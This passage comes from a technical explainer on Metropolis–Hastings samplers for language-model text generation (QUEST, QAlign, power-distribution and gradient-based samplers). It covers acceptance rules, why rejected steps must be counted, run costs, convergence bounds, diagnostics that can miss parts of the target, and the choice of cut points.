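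Faria and colleagues drew their translation proposals at a token temperature of 0.8. To sample from the pure target, the acceptance rule must then also use the probabilities at 0.8, because they determine how often each ending is proposed. Faria and Smith used a temperature of 1 in their experiments, which leaves the base model unchanged. The quick-start example in their released code sets the temperature to 0.7, so anyone who copies it with the short rule samples from a sharper target than the one in the paper. That may be a good choice in practice, but β no longer means quite the same thing.

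Truncation is harder to correct. Many text generators discard all but the most likely tokens at each position before drawing one. If the proposals leave out a token, the chain never reaches any text that needs it, whatever the acceptance rule. The only consistent option is to treat the truncated model as the base model. A limit on response length is also a truncation, although it matters only for prompts where responses often reach the limit. The scripts for the QAlign experiments set this limit at 800 new tokens.

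The proposals may also come from a different model, or from the same model with a different prompt. Faria and Smith consider proposals from a model that criticises and revises its own text. They note that the simple acceptance rule would no longer apply and that one would have to track two sets of token probabilities.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* covers a case where the mismatch is deliberate. Its target is the base model's distribution restricted to texts that satisfy a hard constraint, such as valid inputs for testing a program. The usual approach blocks invalid tokens during generation, which guarantees a valid text but distorts the relative probabilities of the valid ones. The paper uses a Markov chain that proposes only valid texts and accepts or rejects them based on the language model's likelihood, which restores the correct relative probabilities. This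 requires token probabilities, whereas the short rule works with a black-box model.

### A check on three translations

With only three translations, A, B and C, we can check detailed balance by hand. We assume that they have equal lengths and that every cut falls at position 1, so each proposal is a fresh draw from the base model. The tilted rule then always accepts a move to a higher score. It accepts a drop of one point with probability exp(−1) = 0.368 and a drop of two points with probability exp(−2) = 0.135.

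| Move | Target probability of the first text | Probability of the proposal | Acceptance probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.279 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.084 |
| B to A | 0.379 | 0.6 | 0.368 | 0.084 |
| A to C | 0.279 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.028 |
| C to A | 0.343 | 0.6 | 0.135 | 0.028 |
| B to C | 0.379 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.038 |
| C to B | 0.343 | 0.3 | 0.368 | 0.038 |

The product is the share of all steps on which the chain makes that move. The products in each pair of rows are equal, as detailed balance requires. The base model proposes A six times as often as C, but the chain seldom leaves C for A, and the two effects cancel exactly.

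The pure rule accepts upward moves just as often but downward moves less often. The acceptance probability for a move from C to A, for example, falls from 0.135 to 0.023, because the rule also divides by six, the ratio of A's base probability to C's. This raises C's share to 0.67.

### Why a rejected step must count

When the chain rejects a proposal, the sampler records the current text again. The target probability of a text is the share of steps that the chain spends there, and many of the steps at a good text are rejections, so leaving them out would undercount good texts.

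Over 10,000 steps, the chain for the three translations produces on average:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps ending in an accepted proposal | 2,785 | 2,350 | 1,000 |
| Steps ending in a rejection | 0 | 1,435 | 2,430 |
| All steps | 2,785 | 3,785 | 3,430 |
| Share of accepted proposals | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Share of all steps | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

An accepted proposal may repeat the current text, as when the chain is at A and the base model writes A again. The chain never rejects a proposal at A, since none scores lower. At C it rejects about 71% of proposals, and each rejection adds another step at C. A list of only the accepted texts omits these added steps, which halves C's share.

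A list of accepted texts always contains each text in proportion to its target probability times the chance that the chain accepts the next proposal from that text. The most underrepresented texts are therefore those the chain is least likely to leave, which under the tilted rule with equal lengths are the texts with the highest scores. In the example, the average score is 0.50 for the base model, 1.06 for the whole chain and 0.71 for the accepted texts alone, so discarding the rejected steps loses more than 60% of the improvement. It also changes the outcome of a vote, because the most frequent text is B in the full chain but A among the accepted texts, and A has the lowest score and is the most probable text under the base model.

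### What the published versions do

The main text of the QUEST paper correctly states that after a rejection, the next state is the same as the current one, but its pseudocode doesn't follow this rule. The pseudocode increases the counter t, which numbers the texts, only after an acceptance, and returns the texts in order of t. Anyone who implements it literally gets a list of only the accepted texts, with the distortion just described. The pseudocode also drops texts from the start of the run, which still depend on where the chain began, and counts these by acceptances rather than by steps.

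It is unclear whether this affected the reported translation results. Faria and colleagues do analyse the accepted texts in one experiment, where their number falls well below the number of steps when β is small. They also find many repeats among these texts, which they attribute partly to cuts near the end of a sentence, where the base model tends to write the same words again. These repeats are accepted proposals, so they do not make up for the missing rejections. If the average quality scores were also computed from accepted texts alone, they probably understate the average quality of the full chain.

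The QAlign paper has a similar ambiguity. Its procedure keeps the current text after a rejection, but the paper then says it "returns the set of accepted samples". A few paragraphs earlier, the formula for choosing a final answer averages over the whole sequence from the starting text to the last step, which is the correct set. In a later explanation for a wider audience, Gonçalo Faria, the first author of both papers, again describes keeping the previous sample after a rejection.

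For majority voting, which QAlign uses on mathematical and multiple-choice questions, the released code weights the votes correctly. It stores one record per step, with a flag for acceptance. Before counting votes, it inserts the last accepted text again wherever it finds a rejection. The quick-start example prints only the accepted texts, which is fine for reading them but not for computing averages or votes.

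Recording rejections doesn't matter if someone wants only one text and takes the current one after a fixed number of steps, because the current text is the last accepted one either way. The run must still stop after a fixed number of steps, because stopping after a fixed number of acceptances brings the distortion back.

*Source code for llm_samplers.qalign* shows that the open-source library llm-samplers takes only the final text, but differs from QAlign in other ways. It omits the length ratio, which does no harm because every proposal has the same number of tokens as the text it replaces. Its parameter "beta" multiplies the score, so it corresponds to 1/β, and raising it favours high scores more strongly. The library also uses a separate temperature for proposals and doesn't correct for it in the acceptance rule, so that temperature determines the base model in the target. More seriously,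 it draws the cut from the whole sequence, including the prompt. When the cut falls inside the prompt, the model rewrites part of the question, and the reward scores being compared are then for answers to two different questions.

### The cost of a run

The starting text costs N tokens, if all texts have length N. After that, a uniform cut leaves about half the text in place, so each new proposal costs N/2 tokens on average. Counting the starting text as the first of T steps, the total is

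N + (T − 1) · N/2 = (T + 1)N/2

Independent sampling needs T·N tokens for T texts, nearly twice as many. With 128 steps and 40 tokens per text, the chain writes 2,580 tokens, compared with 5,120 for 128 independent samples. (The QUEST paper gets this formula right but then attributes the larger number to its own method, which must be a slip.)

Reusing the prefix takes little computation. A language model can store its intermediate results for tokens it has already processed, and as Faria and Smith note, these remain valid for the prompt and everything before the cut. A reward model that reads from left to right can do the same, but an estimator like CometKiwi processes the source and the whole translation together, so it has to start over after any change.

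The released QAlign code estimates compute in tokens and assumes this reuse. It takes each response to be 500 tokens long and counts 1,000 tokens for an independent sample, half for writing it and half for scoring it. It counts 500 tokens in total for each step of the chain after the first, which is too low whenever the scorer has to reread the full text.

In the translation experiments, QUEST generated half as many tokens as independent sampling but took longer. Drawing 128 samples for each of 2,000 source texts on a single graphics processor took about six hours with QUEST and one hour with independent sampling, or 84 and 14 milliseconds per sample. Independent samples can run in parallel, while a chain cannot begin a step until the scorer has finished with the previous one. Part of the difference also comes from the large quality estimator, which QUEST runs at every step and independent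 sampling does not use. The gap would be smaller in a comparison with reranking, which also scores every candidate. Faria and colleagues suggest training a smaller estimator to imitate the large one.

Running many chains at once helps keep the hardware busy. The QAlign scripts process 32 or 128 prompts in parallel, each with its own chain. But this doesn't shorten the wait for a single answer. The longest QAlign runs had 4,096 steps, which would take about 34 minutes if each step took half a second.

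## How quickly the chain approaches its target

Detailed balance makes the target distribution stationary, but it doesn't establish how close a chain is to that target after 128 steps. QUEST meets the mild conditions for eventual convergence, but those conditions put no limit on how long convergence takes. Theorems that do bound the number of steps often give a very large bound.

### Eventual convergence

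To converge to its target from any starting text, a chain must have the target as its stationary distribution and be both *irreducible* and *aperiodic*. It is irreducible if it can eventually reach every text that has some probability under the target, and aperiodic if it does not run in a fixed cycle. QUEST has both properties because a cut at position 1 can produce any text that the base model can write, including the current one.

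Truncated sampling can remove irreducibility because the chain cannot reach texts that need a discarded token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each position, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9. Under the pure target, the chain can also get stuck with a token from its starting text. If a run starts from a human translation with a token that truncation would discard, the old ending has probability zero under the truncated model for any cut at or before that token. The pure rule multiplies by this zero, so the chain rejects every proposal that would replace the token. The tilted rule has no such factor, so the chain can replace the token but cannot restore it later.

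A chain can meet both conditions and still converge extremely slowly. *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* gives the example of a chain that changes one site at a time in a standard model of magnetism on a large grid at low temperature. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use suffix proposals to sample from a sharpened version of the base model, and warn that the number of steps needed can grow exponentially, especially for long texts.

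### A worst-case bound for the tilted target

The usual measure of closeness is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. It runs from 0 to 1. For the three translations A, B and C, the distance between the base model and the tilted target at β = 1 is 0.32, because the base model gives A a probability of 0.60 and the target gives it 0.28.

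The bound depends on the importance weight w(y) = h(y)/p(y), the ratio of a text's probability under the target to its probability under the base model. Suppose that no weight exceeds M and no text is longer than N tokens. Consider only the steps that cut at position 1. The chain then moves from y to y′ with probability at least

P(y → y′) ≥ (1/n) · p(y′) · min{1, (w(y′)/w(y)) · n/n′}

Replacing p(y′) with h(y′)/w(y′) and moving it inside the minimum gives

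P(y → y′) ≥ h(y′) · min{1/(n · w(y′)), 1/(n′ · w(y))} ≥ h(y′)/(MN)

Whatever the current text, one step therefore reaches each text y′ with at least 1/(MN) of its target probability. Statisticians call this a *minorisation* condition. It lets us describe a step as if the chain first tossed a biased coin. With probability 1/(MN) the coin comes up heads, and the next text is an exact draw from the target. Otherwise the next text comes from some leftover distribution. Nobody has to toss this coin, which exists only in the proof. Once heads has come up, the chain has the target distribution and keeps it, since further steps leave the target unchanged. The distance after t steps is therefore at most the probability that heads has not come up yet:

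distance after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/(MN))^t

With N = 100 and M = e¹⁰, or about 22,000, the product MN is 2.2 million. The bound falls below 0.01 only after about 10 million steps, which would take two months at half a second per step. Published chains run for 128 to 4,096 steps, and after 4,096 the bound is still 0.998, which guarantees almost nothing.

M depends on β and on how rare the best texts are. If ratings stay between 0.01 and 0.99 and are converted to log-odds, as Faria and colleagues do, M can't exceed about 10⁴ at β = 1 or 10⁴⁰ at β = 0.1. Rarity also limits M, whatever the value of β. Texts with the top score have weight M, so their total probability under the target is M times their total probability under the base model, and it can't exceed 1. If 1% of the base model's drafts reach the top score, M is at most 100. With M = 100 and N = 100, the bound falls below 0.01 after about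 46,000 steps.

### Why the bound is pessimistic

The calculation ignores every cut after position 1, which is 99 of the 100 cuts for a text of 100 tokens. It treats all texts as if they had the maximum length. It also has to cover a chain that starts at the text with the largest weight, which is the hardest to leave, even if that text has almost no probability under the target.

The three translations illustrate how much the first two points matter. With fresh draws only and equal lengths, the factor N disappears. The largest weight is 3.43, for C, so the bound is 0.71^t and falls below 0.01 after 14 steps. Since 0.71 is the rejection rate at C, the bound gives the exact rate of convergence for a chain that starts there.

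The formula is the same for the pure target, but the weight is g(y)/p(y), which grows as texts become rarer under the base model, whatever their scores. In the example, C's weight rises to 6.65, and the bound needs 29 steps. The difference is much larger for longer texts. If two equally good translations of 20 tokens have average token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, their weights under the pure target differ by a factor of about 12,000. A chain at the rarer translation accepts a fresh proposal of the common one about once in 12,000 times. Under the tilted target it would always accept, because the scores are equal.

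Nonsense strings make M even larger. A string of 40 tokens that each have a probability of one in a million has a base probability of 10⁻²⁴⁰. With 10¹⁸⁸ possible strings and β = 1, the pure target gives it a probability of around 10⁻¹⁸⁸, so its weight is around 10⁵², which makes M too large to give a useful bound.

### Chains that regenerate everything

Much sharper results exist for chains that generate a completely new text at every step. Statisticians call this method *independence Metropolis–Hastings*, because the proposal doesn't depend on the current text. Because every cut is at position 1, the length ratio disappears, and the chain accepts y′ with probability min{1, w(y′)/w(y)}.

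Mengersen and Tweedie (1996), in *Rates of convergence of the Hastings and Metropolis algorithms*, showed that such a chain converges geometrically (its distance from the target shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step) essentially only if the weights have an upper limit M. *On convergence of importance sampling and other properly weighted samples* credits them with the bound that applies in that case, which is a distance of at most (1 − 1/M)^t after t steps. They also found that general-purpose formulas for convergence rates can be extremely conservative. Such formulas are unnecessary for independence chains on a finite set of states, because Liu worked out the exact rate in 1996, according to *Convergence Rate of Multiple-try Metropolis Independent sampler* (2021).

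*On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) also shows exactly how the starting text affects convergence. Its analysis uses two chains that start from different texts but receive the same proposals and random numbers. If the chain with the larger weight accepts a proposal, so does the other, and the two are identical from then on. The distance between their distributions after t steps is exactly the larger of the two starting texts' rejection probabilities, raised to the power t. Slow convergence in these chains therefore comes from getting stuck at texts with large weights.

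If such texts are rare under the target, they should matter little to a typical run. Daeijavad and Asoodeh (2026), in *Local and Global Contraction Principles for MCMC Mixing*, turn this into a bound. Choose a threshold R, and let δ be the total target probability of all texts with weights above R. Suppose also that the starting distribution gives no text more than L times its target probability, which they call a warm start. Then

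distance after t steps ≤ (L + 1) · [exp(−t(1 − δ)/R) + δ]

They assume that proposals never produce the same state twice, which excludes text. But averaging the exact result above over the starting texts gives the same inequality for text.

Suppose that M is e¹⁰ as before, L is 3, and texts with weights above 100 make up only 1% of the target. After 1,000 steps the new bound is 0.04, while the worst-case bound for the same chain is 0.96. However, δ is hard to estimate because it is an average over the target, which nobody can sample from yet.

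Deligiannidis and colleagues also cover weights with no upper limit. If the average of w^m over the base model's texts is finite for some m above 1, the distance falls at least as fast as 1/t^(m−1), apart from a term that depends on the starting point and vanishes geometrically. They give an example in which the distance falls no faster than this, up to logarithmic factors.

For texts, m depends on β. If the share of drafts that score above u falls off like exp(−λu), the average of w^m is finite for m below λβ. With λβ = 3, the distance falls roughly like 1/t², so ten times as many steps reduce it a hundredfold. If β is lowered by a third, the distance falls roughly like 1/t, and the same increase in steps reduces it only tenfold. Any cap on scores or lengths limits the weights and eventually restores a geometric rate, but if M is far larger than the number of steps, the slower rate probably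 describes the chain better.

### Run length and KL divergence

Brown (2026), in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, gives the most direct answer to how long a run must be. The chain starts from a base-model sample. For any function of the text with values between −1 and 1, Brown compares its average over all T steps with its average under the target. The error of the run is the largest expected difference over all such functions, and is at most 2.

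The theorem concerns a sequence of ever harder problems, for instance with longer and longer texts, and has two conditions:

- The divergence KL(h‖p), which is the average of log w under the target, grows without limit.
- Nearly all of the target's probability lies on texts whose log w is close to that average, in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to 1.

Under these conditions, the logarithm of the required run length, divided by KL(h‖p), approaches 1. So the chain needs roughly exp(KL) steps.

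If a typical target text has weight exp(KL), the typical texts together have a base probability of only about exp(−KL). The base model therefore takes about exp(KL) fresh drafts to produce one of them, and no acceptance rule can select a text that the base model has not proposed. Brown proves that a run somewhat longer than exp(KL) drafts is enough.

The trade-off behind the tilted target penalises this same divergence, with β·KL as the penalty, in units of score, for moving away from the base model. KL is also the logarithm of the computation needed to move that far by fresh sampling.

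Brown also proves that the distribution of the current text approaches the target gradually. In the limit, reducing its distance from the target to 0.1 takes at least 22 times as many steps as reducing it to 0.9, so users can't expect a clear end to the warm-up phase.

### Normally distributed scores

If the base model's scores again follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the mean score rises by sσ and the divergence is s²/2 nats, where s = σ/β. The curve's width does not change.

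The acceptance rate at equilibrium follows from detailed balance. The current score comes from the shifted curve and the proposed score from the original one, so the proposed score minus the current one has mean −sσ and standard deviation √2·σ. A proposal scores higher than the current text with probability Φ(−s/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The chain accepts all of these proposals. At equilibrium, it moves to lower scores as often as to higher ones, so the total acceptance rate is 2Φ(−s/√2).

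| s = σ/β | Rise in mean score | KL in nats | Acceptance rate | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5σ | 0.125 | 72% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1σ | 0.5 | 48% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2σ | 2 | 16% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 3σ | 4.5 | 3.4% | 90 |
| 4 | 4σ | 8 | 0.5% | 2,981 |

Because KL grows with the square of s, halving β raises exp(KL) to the fourth power. At s = 1, a chain accepts almost half of its proposals. At s = 4, a chain at equilibrium would accept less than one proposal on average in 128 steps.

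The last column gives only the order of magnitude and is meaningful only when KL is large. Brown derives the whole error curve for normal scores. After exp(s²/2 + zs) steps, the error is close to 2(1 − Φ(z)). At z = 0, the chain has run for exp(KL) steps and the error is 1, half its maximum. When s = 4, reducing the error to 0.1 requires z = 1.64, which increases the run length from about 3,000 to about 2 million steps.

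This curve holds in the limit of large s, but Brown's lower bound holds for every run length. At s = 4, it gives an error of at least 1.44 after 128 steps and at least 0.88 after 4,096. This is because a chain that only draws fresh texts can't average more than the best text it has seen. The target's average score is 4σ above the base model's mean, while the best of 128 fresh texts is on average only about 2.6σ above it, and the best of 4,096 about 3.6σ.

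In practice, a small β can easily push s into this range. If a translation model's drafts had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale, s would be 0.5 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 0.1. Both values of β are within the range that Faria and colleagues tested. The normal curve would then exaggerate the difficulty if the scores have a ceiling. If one draft in a million reaches the top score, no weight exceeds a million, and KL stays below 13.8 nats however small β is.

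The chain needs fewer steps when its proposals are already closer to the target. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stein Guidance without Gradients*, use such proposals for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. A value function steers each complete generation toward high rewards, and an independence chain then corrects the remaining bias. Under their assumptions, the error falls faster than any power of the number of chain steps, and a more accurate value function makes the initial error smaller.

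### What convergence diagnostics can miss

M, δ and KL are usually unknown, so practitioners check the chain's output instead. A common check is R-hat, which compares the spread between the averages of several chains with the spread of values within each chain. A value close to 1 counts as a pass.

Brown proves that inaccurate runs can pass this check and any other based only on the simulation's output. If none of the chains ever proposes a set of texts that has substantial probability under the target, every chain behaves exactly as it would if the target did not contain those texts. If the chains converge to that reduced target, they agree with each other and R-hat is close to 1, but their averages can be very wrong. In Brown's theorem, the probability of such a false pass tends to 1 if the chance that any chain proposes one of the missing texts tends to 0.

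For example, suppose the quality estimator scores one draft in ten million at 0.95 and all the others at 0.80. On the log-odds scale with β = 0.1, the target increases the probability of each rare draft by a factor of almost 6 million relative to the others, so together the rare drafts have 37% of the target's probability. Four chains of 4,096 steps have a 0.16% chance of proposing even one of them. Otherwise, the chains accept every proposal, give similar statistics such as average length, and miss that 37% of the target.

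Deligiannidis and colleagues show that when two chains share their proposals and one starts a step ahead, the average time until they meet gives a valid upper bound on the distance. In this example, that average is hard to estimate because almost every pair meets at once. One pair in ten million begins with a rare draft in the leading chain and needs around 3.7 million steps to meet. These pairs contribute almost the entire average, but a run of a hundred pairs will almost certainly include none of them.

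A failed check is still informative, because chains that disagree have not converged. A user who only wants better translations may not care about texts that the base model writes once in ten million attempts. But a false pass matters to anyone who reports that the samples represent the target or uses them to estimate an average under it.

### When the chain keeps prefixes

The exact rates and Brown's theorem do not cover QUEST, which usually keeps part of the text at each step. Its chain can be much faster than one that starts over every time. Suppose that a translation has two halves of equal length, that the base model independently gets each half right one time in 100, and that the score counts the correct halves. A fresh draft is entirely correct one time in 10,000. A chain that regenerates the text from the start or from the middle with equal probability, and never accepts a lower score,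 reaches a fully correct translation in about 590 steps on average, because it can keep a correct first half while it tries new second halves.

Keeping prefixes slows the chain down when the error is at the start of the text. If only the first word of a 40-token translation is wrong, only one of the 40 possible cuts can change it, and the base model then has to rewrite the other 39 tokens equally well. Faria and colleagues expect their chain to slow down for this reason once it reaches good translations, where it accepts only minor changes. In the tilted case with uniform cuts, the chain makes each move to a different text with at least 1/N of the probability that the fresh-draft chain does, which explains the factor N in the worst-case bound. How much a chain gains or loses by keeping prefixes also depends on where the cuts fall, as *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026)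 shows for a simplified model of reasoning.

None of these results establishes how long a run needs to be for a real translation model and quality estimator. Faria and colleagues report that the average score kept rising as they added steps to their English–Russian runs. The chain may still have been approaching its target, but an average over the whole run would also keep rising for some time after the chain reached the target, because it includes the early texts.

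## What each step rewrites: single words, whole sentences or endings

The Metropolis–Hastings rule works with any proposal, as long as a program can compute the probability of the move in both directions. Some text samplers regenerate an ending, while others replace single words or rewrite the whole sentence. The kind of move determines which texts the chain can reach in one step and how bad a text it may have to pass through to reach a better one.

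### One word at a time

CGMH, which Miao and colleagues published in 2018, and similar samplers of that period edit single words. In the basic version, as Faria and colleagues describe it, each step picks a position and draws a new word for it from the *full conditional*, the target's distribution over that position with all other words held fixed. A draw from the exact full conditional is always accepted, a special case called Gibbs sampling. But the program has to score the sentence once for every candidate word, so a step with 100 candidates takes 100 runs of the quality estimator, whereas a new ending takes one.

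These samplers take their candidates from the words that a left-to-right language model predicts are likely after the preceding words, so many of them clash with the words that follow. Masked language models such as BERT avoid this because they predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. Goyal and colleagues showed in 2022 that hiding each word in turn and letting BERT fill the gap does not amount to Gibbs sampling, because BERT's predictions for different positions need not fit any single distribution over sentences. They kept BERT's predictions as proposals and added the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which gave better text.

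Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, used the same sampler with external scores. Their score is a weighted sum of the outputs of several models, such as BERT's rating of fluency and a classifier's rating of sentiment. When the task is to revise an existing sentence, the sum also rewards closeness to the original. The target depends on this sum alone, so it is a pure Gibbs target. It avoids the problem of infinitely many strings because the length of the sentence is fixed. If r now stands for the weighted sum, the chain accepts a new word v′ in place of the old word v with probability

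α = min{1, exp(r(y′) − r(y)) · b(v)/b(v′)}

where b is BERT's probability for a word at the hidden position. The sampler goes through all positions 8 to 15 times, which makes 160 to 300 steps for a sentence of 20 tokens.

One-word edits suit tasks where a few words matter. One test, for example, was to make characters in short stories more active by replacing verbs like "wish" with verbs like "pursue". One-word edits do badly when several words have to change together. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of turning "How are you?" into Shakespearean English. To reach "How art thou?", the chain has to pass through "How art you?", which is ungrammatical. If that sentence scores 7 points lower and β is 1, the chain accepts it about once in 1,100 attempts, leaving aside the correction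 for BERT's probabilities. BERT will also rarely propose "art", because it learned from modern English.

### Rewriting the whole sentence

Forristal and colleagues removed this obstacle by having a larger model, Flan-T5-XXL, paraphrase the entire current sentence at each step. Each proposed paraphrase can change several words at once, as well as the sentence's length. The program can easily use the same model to compute the probability of both the paraphrase and the reverse step, from the new sentence back to the old one.

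They tested the sampler on the paraphrases that the language model LLaMA-7B writes for one 13-token sentence, a target from which they could also draw exact samples. The average log-likelihood of 100 samples was closer to that of exact samples after 10 steps of whole-sentence rewriting than after 130 one-word steps. This comparison counts only the runs of LLaMA-7B, which evaluates the target, although each paraphrase from Flan-T5-XXL takes far more computation than filling one gap with BERT.

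However, Flan-T5-XXL often returned the sentence unchanged, which slowed the chain down. Forristal and colleagues therefore altered the acceptance rule, replacing the probability of turning the new sentence back into the old one with the probability that the model leaves the old sentence unchanged. Suppose the model leaves sentence A unchanged 90% of the time, turns A into B 1% of the time, and turns B into A 1% of the time. If B has one ninetieth of A's weight under the target, the correct rule accepts a proposed move from A to B one time in 90, while the altered rule always accepts it. Forristal and colleagues acknowledge that the altered chain is no longer guaranteed to converge to the target, but say that the change worked well in practice. For their style-transfer results they also ran ten chains and kept the text with the best score, so those results reflect selection as well as sampling.

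### Following the gradient

Another group of samplers chooses its edits by calculus. A language model represents each token by a vector called an *embedding*. If the scorer is a neural network that takes the same embeddings as input, a program can compute its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the vectors raises the score fastest. Langevin dynamics, a standard method in physics, repeatedly moves a short distance along the gradient and adds random noise:

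x′ = x + (ε/2) · ∇R(x) + √ε · noise

Here x contains the embeddings of all tokens, R is the logarithm of the target weight, and ε sets the step size. In a continuous space with small steps, the points visited approximately follow the distribution proportional to exp(R). But text is discrete, because only a finite number of vectors are token embeddings.

Du, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, show that three published samplers of this type converge to the wrong distribution, each for its own reason:

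- COLD lets the vectors move freely through the space. It samples from a distribution that has the same formula as the target but spreads its probability over all vectors, including those that belong to no token. The two distributions may have little to do with each other.
- MuCoLa moves to the nearest token embedding after every step. Its moves therefore depend only on the gradients at the tokens, and these do not determine how probable the tokens should be.
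- SVS divides the space into cells, one around each token. To give the tokens their correct probabilities, it would need a kind of volume for each cell, which is infeasible to compute in so many dimensions. It assumes that all the volumes are equal, which is unrealistic for real language models.

A vocabulary of two tokens with embeddings −1 and +1 shows the problem with MuCoLa. Suppose that R has zero gradient at both points but is 5 units higher at +1. The correct probability of +1 is then 99.3%. Because the gradient is zero, MuCoLa moves by noise alone and spends half its time at each token, as it would if both had the same R.

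These errors would not matter if the samplers could apply the Metropolis–Hastings rule, but for MuCoLa, computing a proposal's probability requires another infeasible integral. Du and colleagues avoid the integral by evaluating a formula at every token's embedding and normalising the results, which gives each proposal a known probability. They also prove that, for a restricted class of targets, the error without the rule vanishes as the step size goes to zero, but the mixing time grows exponentially in 1/ε.

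In the main experiment, GPT-2 generated restaurant reviews about a given type of food. The best corrected sampler stayed on topic in 99% of cases, compared with 58% for MuCoLa and 92% for SVS. Its text was also more fluent, with a perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the text, so lower is better) of 5.2, compared with 33.1 for MuCoLa and 13.9 for SVS. Each method generated only 140 sentences of 20 tokens, but the differences are large, so converging to the right distribution seems to matter in practice as well.

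The gradient-based sampler could in principle change many tokens at once, but near convergence it proposed changing at most one per step, and about 15% of its proposals changed nothing. It therefore had the same weaknesses as a sampler that edits one word at a time. Gradient methods also require access to the scorer's internals, whereas QUEST needs only its output.

### New endings and the clustering of accepted cuts

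Faria and colleagues compared word edits with new endings. They took a random sentence from a translation test set and generated 25,000 proposals by three methods: putting a random word at one position, drawing a word from the full conditional, and generating a new ending after a random cut. Both kinds of word edit almost always lowered the score, while about half of the new endings raised it.

This result comes from a single sentence, and at the start of a run a new ending should beat the current one about half the time. If the current translation is an ordinary sample, both endings are drawn from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be better. This symmetry doesn't hold for a word edit, because the rest of the sentence was written to fit the old word. The advantage of new endings shrinks as the chain improves. With normally distributed scores and entirely new drafts, only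 24% of proposals beat the current text at equilibrium when s = σ/β is 1, and 8% when it is 2.

Later in a run, where the cut falls starts to matter. Faria and colleagues found that accepted cuts cluster near the end of the sentence, especially when β is small. A late cut hardly changes the score, while an early cut produces almost an ordinary draft, which seldom scores as well as a text the chain has improved over many steps.

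For example, in a 40-token translation, a quarter of uniform cuts fall in the first ten tokens. If the chain accepts 1% of the proposals from these cuts, the first ten tokens stay the same for 128 further steps in almost three out of four runs. All the translations from such a run start the same way, and an early mistake tends to stay. Faria and colleagues suggest running several chains in parallel or cutting less often in the last few tokens.

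### The power distribution

The most detailed work on where to cut comes from a related problem that involves no external scorer. Karan and Du sample from the *power distribution*, which raises the base model's probability of each whole text to a power γ greater than 1:

π(y|x) = p(y|x)^γ / Z

This is the tilted target with β = 1/(γ − 1) and the model's own log-likelihood, log p(y|x), as the score. Karan and Du use γ = 4, so β is 1/3. The method in effect assumes that likely answers are good. Karan and Du find that likelier solutions are more often correct, but Zenn and Geiping's comparison of answers to the same question suggests that this is partly because easy questions have likelier answers.

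In general, no single token temperature gives the same distribution as raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power. Suppose a text can start with word A, which has a probability of 0.44 and only one possible continuation, or word B, which has a probability of 0.56 and two equally likely continuations. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives A a probability of 55%. Squaring the probabilities of individual words, as a token temperature of 0.5 does, gives A only 38%.

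Karan and Du build the text in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, they run ten Metropolis–Hastings steps. Each step picks a position in the text so far, with equal probability, and regenerates everything from there to the end of the block. The proposals come from the base model at a token temperature of 0.25, so the acceptance rule has to include token probabilities. For answers of 679 tokens, the average length in one of their experiments, the method generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

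The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, rose from 49.6% to 74.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Reinforcement learning on similar problems had brought the same model to 78.5%. On the programming test HumanEval, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 57.3%, above the 53.7% reached with reinforcement learning. Most of these gains do not require a Markov chain, since sampling at a token temperature of 0.25 gave 69.0% and 51.2%. The chain added about six points on each test.

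### Cutting where the model hesitates

*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, by Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, keeps this sampler and changes only how the cut points are chosen. A mathematical solution contains a few consequential decisions, such as whether to use induction or contradiction, and many tokens that carry them out. Uniformly chosen cuts mostly fall among the tokens that carry out decisions.

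To find the decisions, Zhou and colleagues use the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution:

hₜ = −Σ p(v | tokens before t) · log p(v | tokens before t)

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The entropy is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the next token and high when many tokens are plausible. Since it often stays high for a while after a decision, they look for the place where it rises. The *entropy jump* at position t is Δₜ = max{0, hₜ − hₜ₋₁}, and they draw each cut with a probability proportional to the fourth power of its jump.

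The acceptance rule must correct for this choice. The jump at the cut depends only on the tokens that both texts share, so it cancels, and the correction is S/S′, where S is the sum of Δₜ⁴ over the old text and S′ is the sum over the new one. This replaces the length ratio n/n′. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also cuts at high-entropy positions but omits the correction, so its chain only approximates the power distribution. In the paper's measurements, the omitted factor was usually close to 1.

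Cuts at entropy jumps fall at real decisions more often than uniform cuts do, but most still miss them. Zhou and colleagues regenerated solutions to the MATH500 problems from various cuts, 16 times per cut. On average, the number of different final answers was 63% of the number of attempts for cuts at the largest entropy jumps and 47% for cuts at the smallest. The researchers also had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol assess cuts without telling it which method had chosen them. It classified 19.6% of the entropy-based cuts and 5.6% of the uniform ones as points where the solution could have taken a substantially different course.

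### The reasoning-tree theorem

Zhou and colleagues also prove that such cuts can speed up mixing, in a model they call a *reasoning tree*. Every path from the root of the tree to a leaf is a possible text of T tokens. At most nodes only one token can follow. At the others, the branch nodes, the text makes a decision. The theorem assumes that the tree is nearly symmetric:

- Every path has almost the same probability under the target, within a factor of e^η of the uniform distribution.
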